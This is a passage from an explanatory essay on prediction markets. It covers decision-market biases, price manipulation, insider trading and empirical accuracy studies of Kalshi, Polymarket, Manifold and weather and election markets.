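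The information has to become public to have this effect. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, people can give up one unit of corn now for an extra 2.5 units in whichever state they choose. At the original prices, the extra corn is worth 0.75 in state *a* and 1.25 in state *b*, so everyone invests for state *b*. Someone who secretly knows that state *a* is coming also invests for state *b*, then sells her claims to that corn for 1.25 and buys more than four units in state *a*, instead of the 2.5 she could have produced. Producing corn for state *a* becomes the more profitable choice, for her and everyone else, only after prices change.

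A prediction market can be useful here because its price can make a trader's private information public while there is still time to plant something else. The value of that information depends on how it changes what gets planted, and the trader's profit doesn't measure it.

### Two equilibria

Dow and Gorton built a model in which traders study a company's investment opportunities only if its managers will act on what the traders find. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will be worth either 140 or 40, with equal probability. On average it is worth 90, so a manager who knows nothing more should not build it.

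In one equilibrium, traders pay to find out which kind of factory it is, the share price reflects what they find, and the manager builds when the price is high. If the price were a perfect guide, she would build half of the time and gain 40 each time, for an average of 20. In the model, she retires before a project pays off, so shareholders tie her pay to the later share price. That price must also be informative, or her pay would give her no reason to choose well.

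In the other equilibrium, the manager ignores the price and never builds. Traders then have nothing to gain by studying the proposed factories, so the price contains no information about them, and the manager is right to ignore it. Dow and Gorton proved that when information is cheap enough, this equilibrium exists exactly when the average project loses money.

Prices in the bad equilibrium are efficient in the strictest usual sense because they reflect everything that anyone knows, even though nobody knows anything useful. Dow and Gorton rejected as unworkable the alternative standard that prices should reflect whatever people could have found out. Any economy offers endless opportunities for research, and we would have to work out which were worth the cost before we could say whether prices met that standard.

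An organisation that opens an internal prediction market should expect the same problem. If employees think management will ignore the prices, those with relevant information have less reason to trade on it, and the prices will then contain too little information to be worth consulting.

### When acting on the price changes it

A decision-maker who does follow the price can have the opposite problem. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies boards that use the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive, and regulators that use it to decide whether to help a bank.

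Suppose a board wants to replace its chief executive if the company would be worth less than 100 under her. Replacing her would add 20. The traders know what the company would be worth under her. If it is 90, they expect her to go, and the shares trade at 110. If it is 110, they expect her to stay, and the shares also trade at 110. At that price, the board can't tell whether to replace her.

A board can learn the company's exact value from the price if its own estimate is already accurate enough. If that estimate is never off by more than 9, the board can distinguish a company worth 90 from one worth 110, and the price then gives it the exact figure. If the estimate can be off by more than 10, there is no rational expectations equilibrium. The simplest example is a board that knows only the price. If 90 and 110 led to the same price, the board would have to do the same thing in both cases,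 but the company's value would then differ and so would the price. If they led to different prices, the board could tell them apart and would replace the chief executive only at 90, so both prices would be 110. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote a price for fear of losing money.

The same thing could happen with an event contract on whether a bank will fail. A price of 0.10 might mean that the bank is sound, or that it is close to collapse and everyone expects a rescue. The price would be accurate in either case, but the regulator could not tell from it what to do.

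Another prediction market can solve the problem. Bond and colleagues proved that if traders can also buy a contract that pays 1 when the board replaces the chief executive, the board can always act as it would with full information. The shares cost 110 whether the company would be worth 90 or 110 with its current chief executive, but the new contract costs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The board learns from the contract's price what traders expect it to do, and in equilibrium it does what they expect. This works only if outsiders can verify what the board did.

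In later models, traders can have less incentive to trade when they expect someone to act on prices. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) point out that someone who knows a company is in trouble has less to gain from betting against it if her trades may prompt a rescue. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government sometimes does best to commit to limiting its reliance on market prices.

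### Contracts on a choice

Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on an outcome separately for each option and the exchange cancels the bets on the options not chosen. He called government by such markets futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of Tesla's board considering whether to fire Elon Musk. One market would forecast the share price if he is fired, another would forecast it if he stays, and the board would compare the two forecasts.

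These prices forecast what will happen when the board makes a choice, which can differ from the effect of that choice. Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and a new chief executive would raise its share price by 10 in either case.

| State of the company | Shares if the chief executive stays | Shares if the board fires her |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 200 | 210 |
| In trouble | 100 | 110 |

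Suppose also that only the board knows whether the company is in trouble, and that traders expect it to fire her only in that case. A contract on the share price if she is fired is then worth 110, and one on the share price if she stays is worth 200. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but someone who took them as advice would conclude that firing her would lower the share price by 90.

The 2015 LessWrong post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection with a story about a presidential election. Hanson had been discussing it since 1999 as "decision selection bias". In *Decision Selection Bias* he replies that the bias arises only when the decision-maker has information that the prices don't reflect. To remedy this, he proposes letting the market decide directly, or letting people with the board's information trade, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made. If the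 company's board knew no more than the traders and followed the prices, the contracts would be worth 160 and 150, and the advice would be right.

Dynomight answered with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser uses the market prices to choose which coin to flip, and traders want heads. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and bets on B are cancelled. A bet on B therefore counts only if B lands heads, so traders should pay nearly $1 for it from the start. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid B well above A.

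That does no harm if the organiser waits for the close. Dynomight's second version makes waiting impossible to rely on. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. If the organiser always flips the coin with the higher price, B is worth

0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

before the truth is known, because half of the time the market closes first, and the other half B counts only if it lands heads. So if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but the same formula gives 0.62 for a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads, which would still beat A.

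Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He advises against any sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives and somebody then decides. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. A board that schedules its decisions could do this, but it is harder in a crisis, when the news and the need to decide arrive together.

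Making some decisions at random can also help separate cause from correlation. Hanson suggests that a system for adopting proposals should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. A reader of his post asked whether the contracts would then have to depend on the lottery, and the example of the chief executive suggests that they would. If a lottery saves her in 5% of the cases in which the board wants to fire her, a contract on the share price whenever she stays falls only from 200 to about 195. But a contract that counts only when the lottery saves her is worth 100, and comparing this with 110, the price if she is fired, gives the true effect of firing her. The drawbacks are that the board must sometimes keep someone it wants to fire, and that traders tie up money in bets that are usually cancelled.

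### Exaggerating the worse option

Even if everyone with relevant information trades, they may not want to reveal what they know. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that the exchange cancels bets on rejected options, so those bets cost nothing, and cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that experts can gain from this.

Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success. The market forecast is 60% for product A, which is correct, and 20% for product B. A trader knows that B's true chance is 50%. The market operator pays the trader $100 for each point by which she improves the quadratic score, but only on the product the company launches.

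If she honestly moves B to 50%, the company launches A and she earns nothing. If she moves B to 61%, the company launches B. Her forecast is too high by 11 points, but the old one was too low by 30, so she earns $7.79 on average. The company has a 50% chance of success instead of 60%. A second trader who knows the truth has little reason to correct her forecast, because if he moves B back to 50%, the company launches A and he earns nothing either.

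The company can remove the temptation to misreport by choosing partly at random. Suppose it always leaves at least a 5% chance of launching the product with the lower forecast, and divides each payment by the probability of the launch that triggered it. The trader then earns $9 on average by reporting 50% and $7.79 by reporting 61%, whichever product the company is likely to launch. But when B has only a 5% chance of being launched, payments on it are twenty times as large. A trader who reports 50% gains $780 if B is launched and succeeds, and loses $420 if it is launched and fails. The company also has to follow through and launch the product it thinks worse one time in twenty.

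### Pushing the price

In an ordinary prediction market, the manipulator's bets stand, so pushing the price costs her money. Suppose the right probability is 60% and a campaign wants the price at 0.70. With a logarithmic market maker whose *b* is $1,000, each push from 0.60 to 0.70 costs the campaign $22.58 on average. Whoever pushes the price back earns the same amount on average, so manipulation adds to the reward for accurate trading.

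Laboratory tests of this argument have had mixed results. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported an experiment in which half of the traders had an incentive to push the price up. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without such traders, because the other traders expected the bias and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. In a later experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter, well-funded traders whose only aim was to manipulate the price made it uninformative and misled people who were using it to make forecasts. The difference between the two kinds of manipulator matters in practice, because a campaign that wants a good headline may not care how much it loses on its trades.

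Field evidence is also mixed. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and found that the effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still visible. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more volume, or a probability that people could look up elsewhere. Traders had no real money to gain by correcting mistakes, so the results are a weak guide to real-money markets such as Kalshi or Polymarket.

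Newman's *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* includes the Intrade contracts on John McCain in September and October 2008 among its cases. In 2012, according to a study by David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, a single Intrade trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign and lost around $4 million. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look stronger, or may have been hedging or simply wrong, and people who saw the price could not tell which.

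### Changing the outcome

Some traders can make a forecast come true. On an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been watching a prediction market on the words the company would use. He read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", and the contracts on those words paid out. The sums were small and Armstrong treated it as a joke. In November, US prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with arranging particular pitches in advance so that gamblers could bet on them.

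In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das modelled traders who help determine the result. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate a teacher good (1) or bad (0), and a contract pays the average of their ratings. An operator opens the market at 0.50 and pays $100 for each point of quadratic score. Ann trades first, Ben may trade after her, and both then submit their ratings.

If Ben is unlikely to trade, he will probably rate the teacher honestly, so Ann predicts his rating and the price reflects what she expects. If he is likely to trade, they can collude without speaking. Ann moves the price to 0.25, Ben moves it to 0, and both rate the teacher bad. Ann earns $18.75 and Ben earns $6.25. Ann stops at 0.25 to give Ben a reason to join in. If she moved the price straight to 0, he would earn $25 by rating the teacher good and moving the price to 0.50.

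The final price matches the ratings exactly, and would score better than any honest forecast of them. But Ben's rating no longer depends on what he thinks of the teacher, so a head who wanted to know about the teaching has learned almost nothing and has also ruined the ratings.

The risk that traders will manipulate an outcome is greatest where one or two people control it and can bet a lot on it. A single voter can hardly swing a national election, but Chakraborty and Das point to congressional staff, referees and software engineers, who have more influence over the events they might bet on. An engineer knows whether a product will ship on time partly because she can delay it. Her knowledge makes her trades informative, but she could also bet on a delay and then cause it.

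### Should insiders trade?

The case for letting insiders trade is that they know the answer. Fraternity members who had heard about Jeff Bezos's plans pushed the price of the Super Bowl contract towards the truth, which informed anyone who read it. Henry Manne made a similar argument about company shares in the 1960s. Hanson's remedy for biased decision markets even relies on trades by people who have the decision-maker's information. But those people may also influence the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* mentions the worry that a chair could bet in both markets and then fire Musk or keep him, depending on which bet would win.

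The argument against letting insiders trade is that they drive away everyone else. Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay 1 or 0, and a dealer sets prices to break even. If 10% of customers know the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random, the dealer must sell at 0.55 and buy at 0.45. A researcher whose poll puts the chance of a payout at 60% can still expect to profit by buying. If 40% of customers know the outcome, the dealer must sell at 0.70 and buy at 0.30. The researcher can no longer profit from her poll, so she won't commission another.

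Insiders who trade early make up for the harm they do, because a few of their trades bring the price close to the truth. Those who learn the answer only at the last moment do more harm. Fear of trading against them can discourage research for months, and they correct the price only on the final evening. So far this fear seems to have had little effect on Kalshi, where Bartlett and O'Hara found that the people posting offers gain more from optimistic buyers than they lose to insiders. But those buyers might eventually learn to stay away.

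Hirshleifer's question also applies to an insider's few hours of advantage. In the days before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, someone using a new Polymarket account bet roughly $30,000 on his removal from power and made more than $400,000. In February, Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian over allegedly using classified information to bet on military operations. Trades like these make the price more accurate, but few members of the public could have used a few hours' notice of a raid to decide better, and the people with the most to gain from reading the price correctly were the raid's targets.

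## How accurate real prediction markets have been

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Nobody can check this from one forecast, since a wet June doesn't refute a 70% chance of a dry one. It takes hundreds of forecasts, and even then calibration is a weaker test than it sounds.

### Calibration and the Brier score

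Suppose every team in a league wins 70% of its home games and 30% of its away games, and so finishes the season with as many wins as losses. A forecaster who gives each team a 50% chance in every game is perfectly calibrated, both for the league as a whole and for each team. But her forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win a particular game, because they ignore home advantage, which every fan knows about.

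The Brier score picks up what calibration misses. For each forecast, we take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The quadratic rule that paid forecasters in earlier examples subtracts the same quantity from their payment. The score splits into three parts:

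Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To find the calibration error, we group the forecasts by stated probability and average the squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and how often events happened overall. It is high when a forecaster separates what will happen from what won't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.25 when half of the events happen.

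| Forecast for each team in each game | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% always | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% at home, 30% away | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 90% at home, 10% away | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0%, right 99 times in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 90% and 10% knows about home advantage but exaggerates it so much that she scores no better than someone who ignores it. The one who names a winner every time is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the others. Decker (2026) uses a similar comparison in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* to argue that calibration is "kind of a dumb standard".

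People who call prediction markets accurate may mean that prices are calibrated, that prices beat other forecasts, or that prices contain dispersed knowledge found nowhere else. Only the last of these is Hayek's claim. In the league, a trader using only last season's results, which are public, could set calibrated prices of 0.70 and 0.30 and beat a newspaper that gave every team 50%. To test Hayek's claim, we have to compare prices with the best forecast anyone could make from public information.

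### A million forecasts

In 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a calibration study in the journal PNAS. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), it covers 1,014,122 forecasts on twelve subjects over ten years, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Overall, events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) praised this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

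Prices are about right on average, but they err in opposite directions on different subjects. Probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for election-related events. An analyst should therefore adjust the price of a contract on a war down a little. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which uses 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, also finds that calibration varies by subject. On Kalshi, the subject, the time left before settlement and the size of the trade together explain 87% of the variation in calibration.

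Good calibration is consistent with the heavy losses on cheap Kalshi contracts, because a 2-cent error in the price is 40% of a 5-cent stake.

Dickerson and colleagues found that forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they became more accurate mostly because their resolution improved, meaning that people got better at telling which events would happen. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from the early calibration that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The early calibration may show less than that, because forecasts can be calibrated without much knowledge. A year before an election with ten equally obscure candidates, someone who knows nothing about any of them can give each a 10% chance and be calibrated, since one of the ten will win.

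The study also provides little evidence about prices in particular. Manifold uses play money, and people on Metaculus state probabilities instead of trading. If all four platforms are calibrated, neither real money nor trading can be necessary for calibration.

In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the company reports both calibration and skill for 1,141 of its own markets over twelve years. The average calibration error was under one percentage point, which is close to perfect. The skill score, which measures how far the Brier score improves on chance, was 45.6%, so a great deal of uncertainty remained.

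Decker instead used Brier scores to assess the large exchanges. Their prices consistently beat his benchmarks, including Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths, except for bookmakers' odds on sports, which are also market prices. He acknowledges that he can't say exactly how much information the markets added, because he can't tell what people would have believed without them.

Decker also asked whether more money makes prices more accurate. Large markets were not generally more accurate than small ones, but that may be because people bet more on questions that are hard to answer. He therefore looked at money that traders had won by luck. Suppose two Polymarket traders bet on opposite sides of an election, and one also bets on New York's weather while the other also bets on basketball. If the election is a coin toss, chance decides whether the winnings go into weather or basketball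 markets. Decker found that such windfalls did not change prices or accuracy in the short run.

This result eases the worry that a trader who becomes richer will pull the price towards her own belief, as happens in the model of traders with logarithmic utility. On Polymarket, other traders apparently took the opposite side and kept the price where it was. The result is also what we should expect if accuracy comes from information, since a trader learns nothing about the weather from a lucky election bet. Decker thinks the prospect of a larger market may still lead people to invest in better forecasts, an effect his method can't detect.

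### Tomorrow's high temperature

Weather is a good test of Hayek's claim because public forecasts are excellent, free and easy to collect. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares these forecasts with Kalshi prices on 7,590 city-days in seven US cities.

For each city, Kalshi lists several contracts, each paying if the next day's high temperature falls within a certain range. Weighting the midpoint of each range by its contract's price gives a forecast in degrees. If the ranges centred on 80.5, 82.5 and 84.5 °F trade at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, the forecast is 0.20 × 80.5 + 0.50 × 82.5 + 0.30 × 84.5 = 82.7 °F. Crosier measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

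The best public forecast was the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service compiles from many weather models. An hour after trading opened on the day before the forecast date, the blend's error was 2.70 °F and the market's was 2.44 °F, about 10% lower. The market did better in every city except Miami, where tropical air makes the temperature easy to predict. Its lead was largest when forecasting was hard, at 10% to 16% from November to June compared with 1% to 4% from July to October.

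These figures show that prices beat other forecasts, but traders can read every public forecast before they bet. Crosier therefore also combined six public forecasts. He recalculated their weights every day using only data from earlier days, so a diligent reader could have made the same forecast without placing a bet.

| How much lower the market's error was than that of | Opening hour, day before | Evening before | Morning of the day |
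|---|---|---|---|
| National Blend of Models | 9.8% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Combination of six public forecasts | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| The same combination, including thinly traded markets | 1.9% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

Combining public forecasts thus accounts for most of the market's lead. The remaining lead is small, about 0.07 °F at the opening, and the 0.7% in the last row is not statistically significant. In 2026, Patrick Brown compared temperature prices on another exchange with twenty forecasts and also found that the market's lead was much smaller over a combination of forecasts than over any single one.

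Even this small lead need not come from private knowledge. One of the six forecasts, called LAMP, uses live readings from weather stations and is issued every hour, but the archive Crosier used keeps only four issues a day. With thinly traded markets included, the market's lead was 1.9% at the opening, when the latest LAMP issue available for his combination was two hours old. It was 3.2% in the evening, when the issue was four hours old, and 0.7% in the morning, when it was about twenty minutes old. Three points can't prove much, but traders may have been ahead partly because they could see more recent temperatures.

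Crosier's other evidence is that the National Blend moves towards the market about four times as far as the market moves towards the National Blend, though both movements are tiny. After a typical disagreement of 1.49 °F, the National Blend moved 0.063 °F towards the market at its next update. After a typical revision of the National Blend, the market moved 0.016 °F towards it. By its last update, the National Blend had closed only about 15% of the gap. Traders evidently don't wait for the official update, perhaps because they have already seen the observations and models behind it.

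The temperature markets are therefore strong evidence that prices can beat a very good forecast, but weak evidence that prices pool private knowledge scattered among many people. Prices may still reflect some local knowledge, such as a trader's observation that cold fronts reach Chicago earlier than the models predict, although a careful statistician could find that pattern in the public record. Either way, a power company can get a good combination of forecasts from market prices without having to build one. This is valuable because each extra degree on a hot day in Chicago adds 340 to 480 megawatts to peak demand for electricity.

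### Will I finish my thesis?

Manifold users often open markets on their own plans, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people. Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans, and that observers are less so because they think about how similar plans usually turn out. A market full of observers ought to correct the optimism.

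The final prices of markets on goals averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the goals were achieved. In markets on outside events, prices were less than one percentage point too high. Some of the difference arises because markets on goals more often ended at middling prices. But even at the same price, goals were achieved 2.2 percentage points less often than outside events occurred.

The optimism came from the observers. Prices were not too high when the markets opened, but they became too high within a day, even when the person who set the goal never traded. The error was largest a week before the close. On the first day, observers pushed prices on outside events down towards the rate at which such events happen, but they didn't do this for people's goals. But markets on things the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced.

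The correction came late, and 38% of the movement towards the right answer came from the orders of the person with the goal. In markets on outside events, the creators' orders supplied 9%. Observers who had dealt with the person before picked winners no better than strangers did.

Marking all these prices down does little to correct them. When Chen and colleagues applied a correction learned from earlier markets, forecasts improved by only 1.5%, because the main fault was that prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't (poor resolution). Someone writing a thesis knows whether she has written anything this week, but the other traders have nothing to pool until she trades or tells them. These markets use play money and typically attract nine observers, so they are a poor guide to how large the bias would be on Kalshi, but they show that a price can stay wrong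 while the person on the spot knows better.

### Elections

Bettors in New York traded openly on US presidential elections from the 1880s to 1940, and their odds picked the winner in nearly every race. The modern record starts with the Iowa markets. As Maresca recounts, Joyce Berg and colleagues compared Iowa's prices with 964 polls over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The price was closer to the final vote than the poll was 74% of the time, and on the eve of an election it missed by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

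Polls are easy to beat, however, because they ask people how they would vote now, while traders bet on the election result. Statistical models that turn polls into forecasts are a fairer comparison. Crane and Strumpf compared them with markets for the 2024 elections, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. The table gives average daily Brier scores for roughly the last month of the campaign, except for the House district contracts, which traded only for the last six days.

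| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The result for the presidency is less decisive than it looks, because it rests on a single event. Kalshi gave Donald Trump an average chance of about 57%, and the models gave him about 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored worse than the models, at about 0.33 to their 0.25. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent races would, because Trump won all of them and their polls tend to err in the same direction. The Senate races are a better test, and in those the exchanges and FiveThirtyEight were nearly tied.

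In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate than Kalshi's prices. Someone who bet against those prices whenever the model's forecasts differed from them would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. FiveThirtyEight published its forecasts, so Kalshi's prices had left out public information. Traders bet only $236,000 across all 24 districts, which may have been too little to make reading the forecasts worthwhile. Six days are too few, however, to rule out bad luck as the reason Kalshi's prices did worse.

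Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang took a less positive view of the markets in the same election, as Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains. They studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign and found that 93% of those on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures are hard to interpret because even perfect prices can point to the wrong outcome. If an exchange listed only events with a 67% chance and correctly priced each at 0.67, its prices would point to the right outcome 67% of the time. The exchanges also listed different questions. Polymarket had many such as whether a candidate would say a certain word, and once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, it was not significantly less accurate than Kalshi. Like Decker, they found that busier markets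 were not more accurate.

Their evidence on consistency is more damaging. The prices of Trump and Harris contracts should add up to $1, but on 62 of the last 65 days they didn't, and the opportunities to profit from this increased as the election approached. Prices for the same contract also differed between exchanges and often moved differently from day to day. PredictIt gave Trump a lower chance than Polymarket did, perhaps because of its limit on stakes, and the gap persisted even though traders on each exchange could see the other's price.

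Part of Polymarket's higher price may have come from one trader, who reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump. He later told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If those polls moved the price, it reflected information missing from every public model, as Hayek's argument requires. But Trump's victory alone can't show whether the trader was well informed or lucky.

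A favourite's loss does not by itself show that a market's prices are inaccurate. If prices are calibrated, candidates at 27.5% should win more than a quarter of the time. Polymarket gave Benjamin Netanyahu that chance of becoming prime minister before voting began in Israel's election in October 2026, and gave Gadi Eisenkot 56%, according to IsraelInfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* (2026). People had bet more than $70 million on the contract. The first exit polls then put Netanyahu ahead, and the article's headline called the forecast a failure.

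### Other ways to pool judgement

Professional forecasters already publish predictions for many of the economic outcomes that Kalshi lists. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found Kalshi's forecasts of US interest rate decisions as accurate as Wall Street's. Crane and Strumpf cite research by Diercks, Katz and Wright that found Kalshi at least as accurate as Bloomberg's survey of economists on inflation and unemployment. A free price that does as well is useful to readers without access to the professional forecasts. But its accuracy is weak evidence that the market aggregates dispersed knowledge, since traders could have matched the economists by copying them.

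If combining a market price with another forecast is more accurate than the price alone, the price does not reflect all the available information. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system built on language models that searches the news and makes its own estimates. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price. Traders had therefore not made full use of the news, even with plenty of money at stake. The system used models from 2025, so its accuracy relative to the price may be different today.

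The closest rival to a market is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and an organiser combines them. The organiser can give more weight to people with good records, whereas a market gives more weight to people who bet more. Chen and colleagues note that in one large forecasting tournament, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of people's stated probabilities. But a simple average is the crudest way to combine them. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found no significant difference in accuracy between a prediction market and polls of forecasters who worked in teams.

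Accuracy did depend on who took part. Small groups of forecasters with excellent records beat larger crowds, whether they traded or answered polls. If accuracy came mainly from facts scattered among many people, the larger crowds should have done better. On the geopolitical questions in that tournament, finding a few people who were good at weighing public evidence seems to have mattered more than gathering scattered facts. This is closer to the panel of experts that Hayek allowed for than to his example of a shipper who knows about half-empty steamers.
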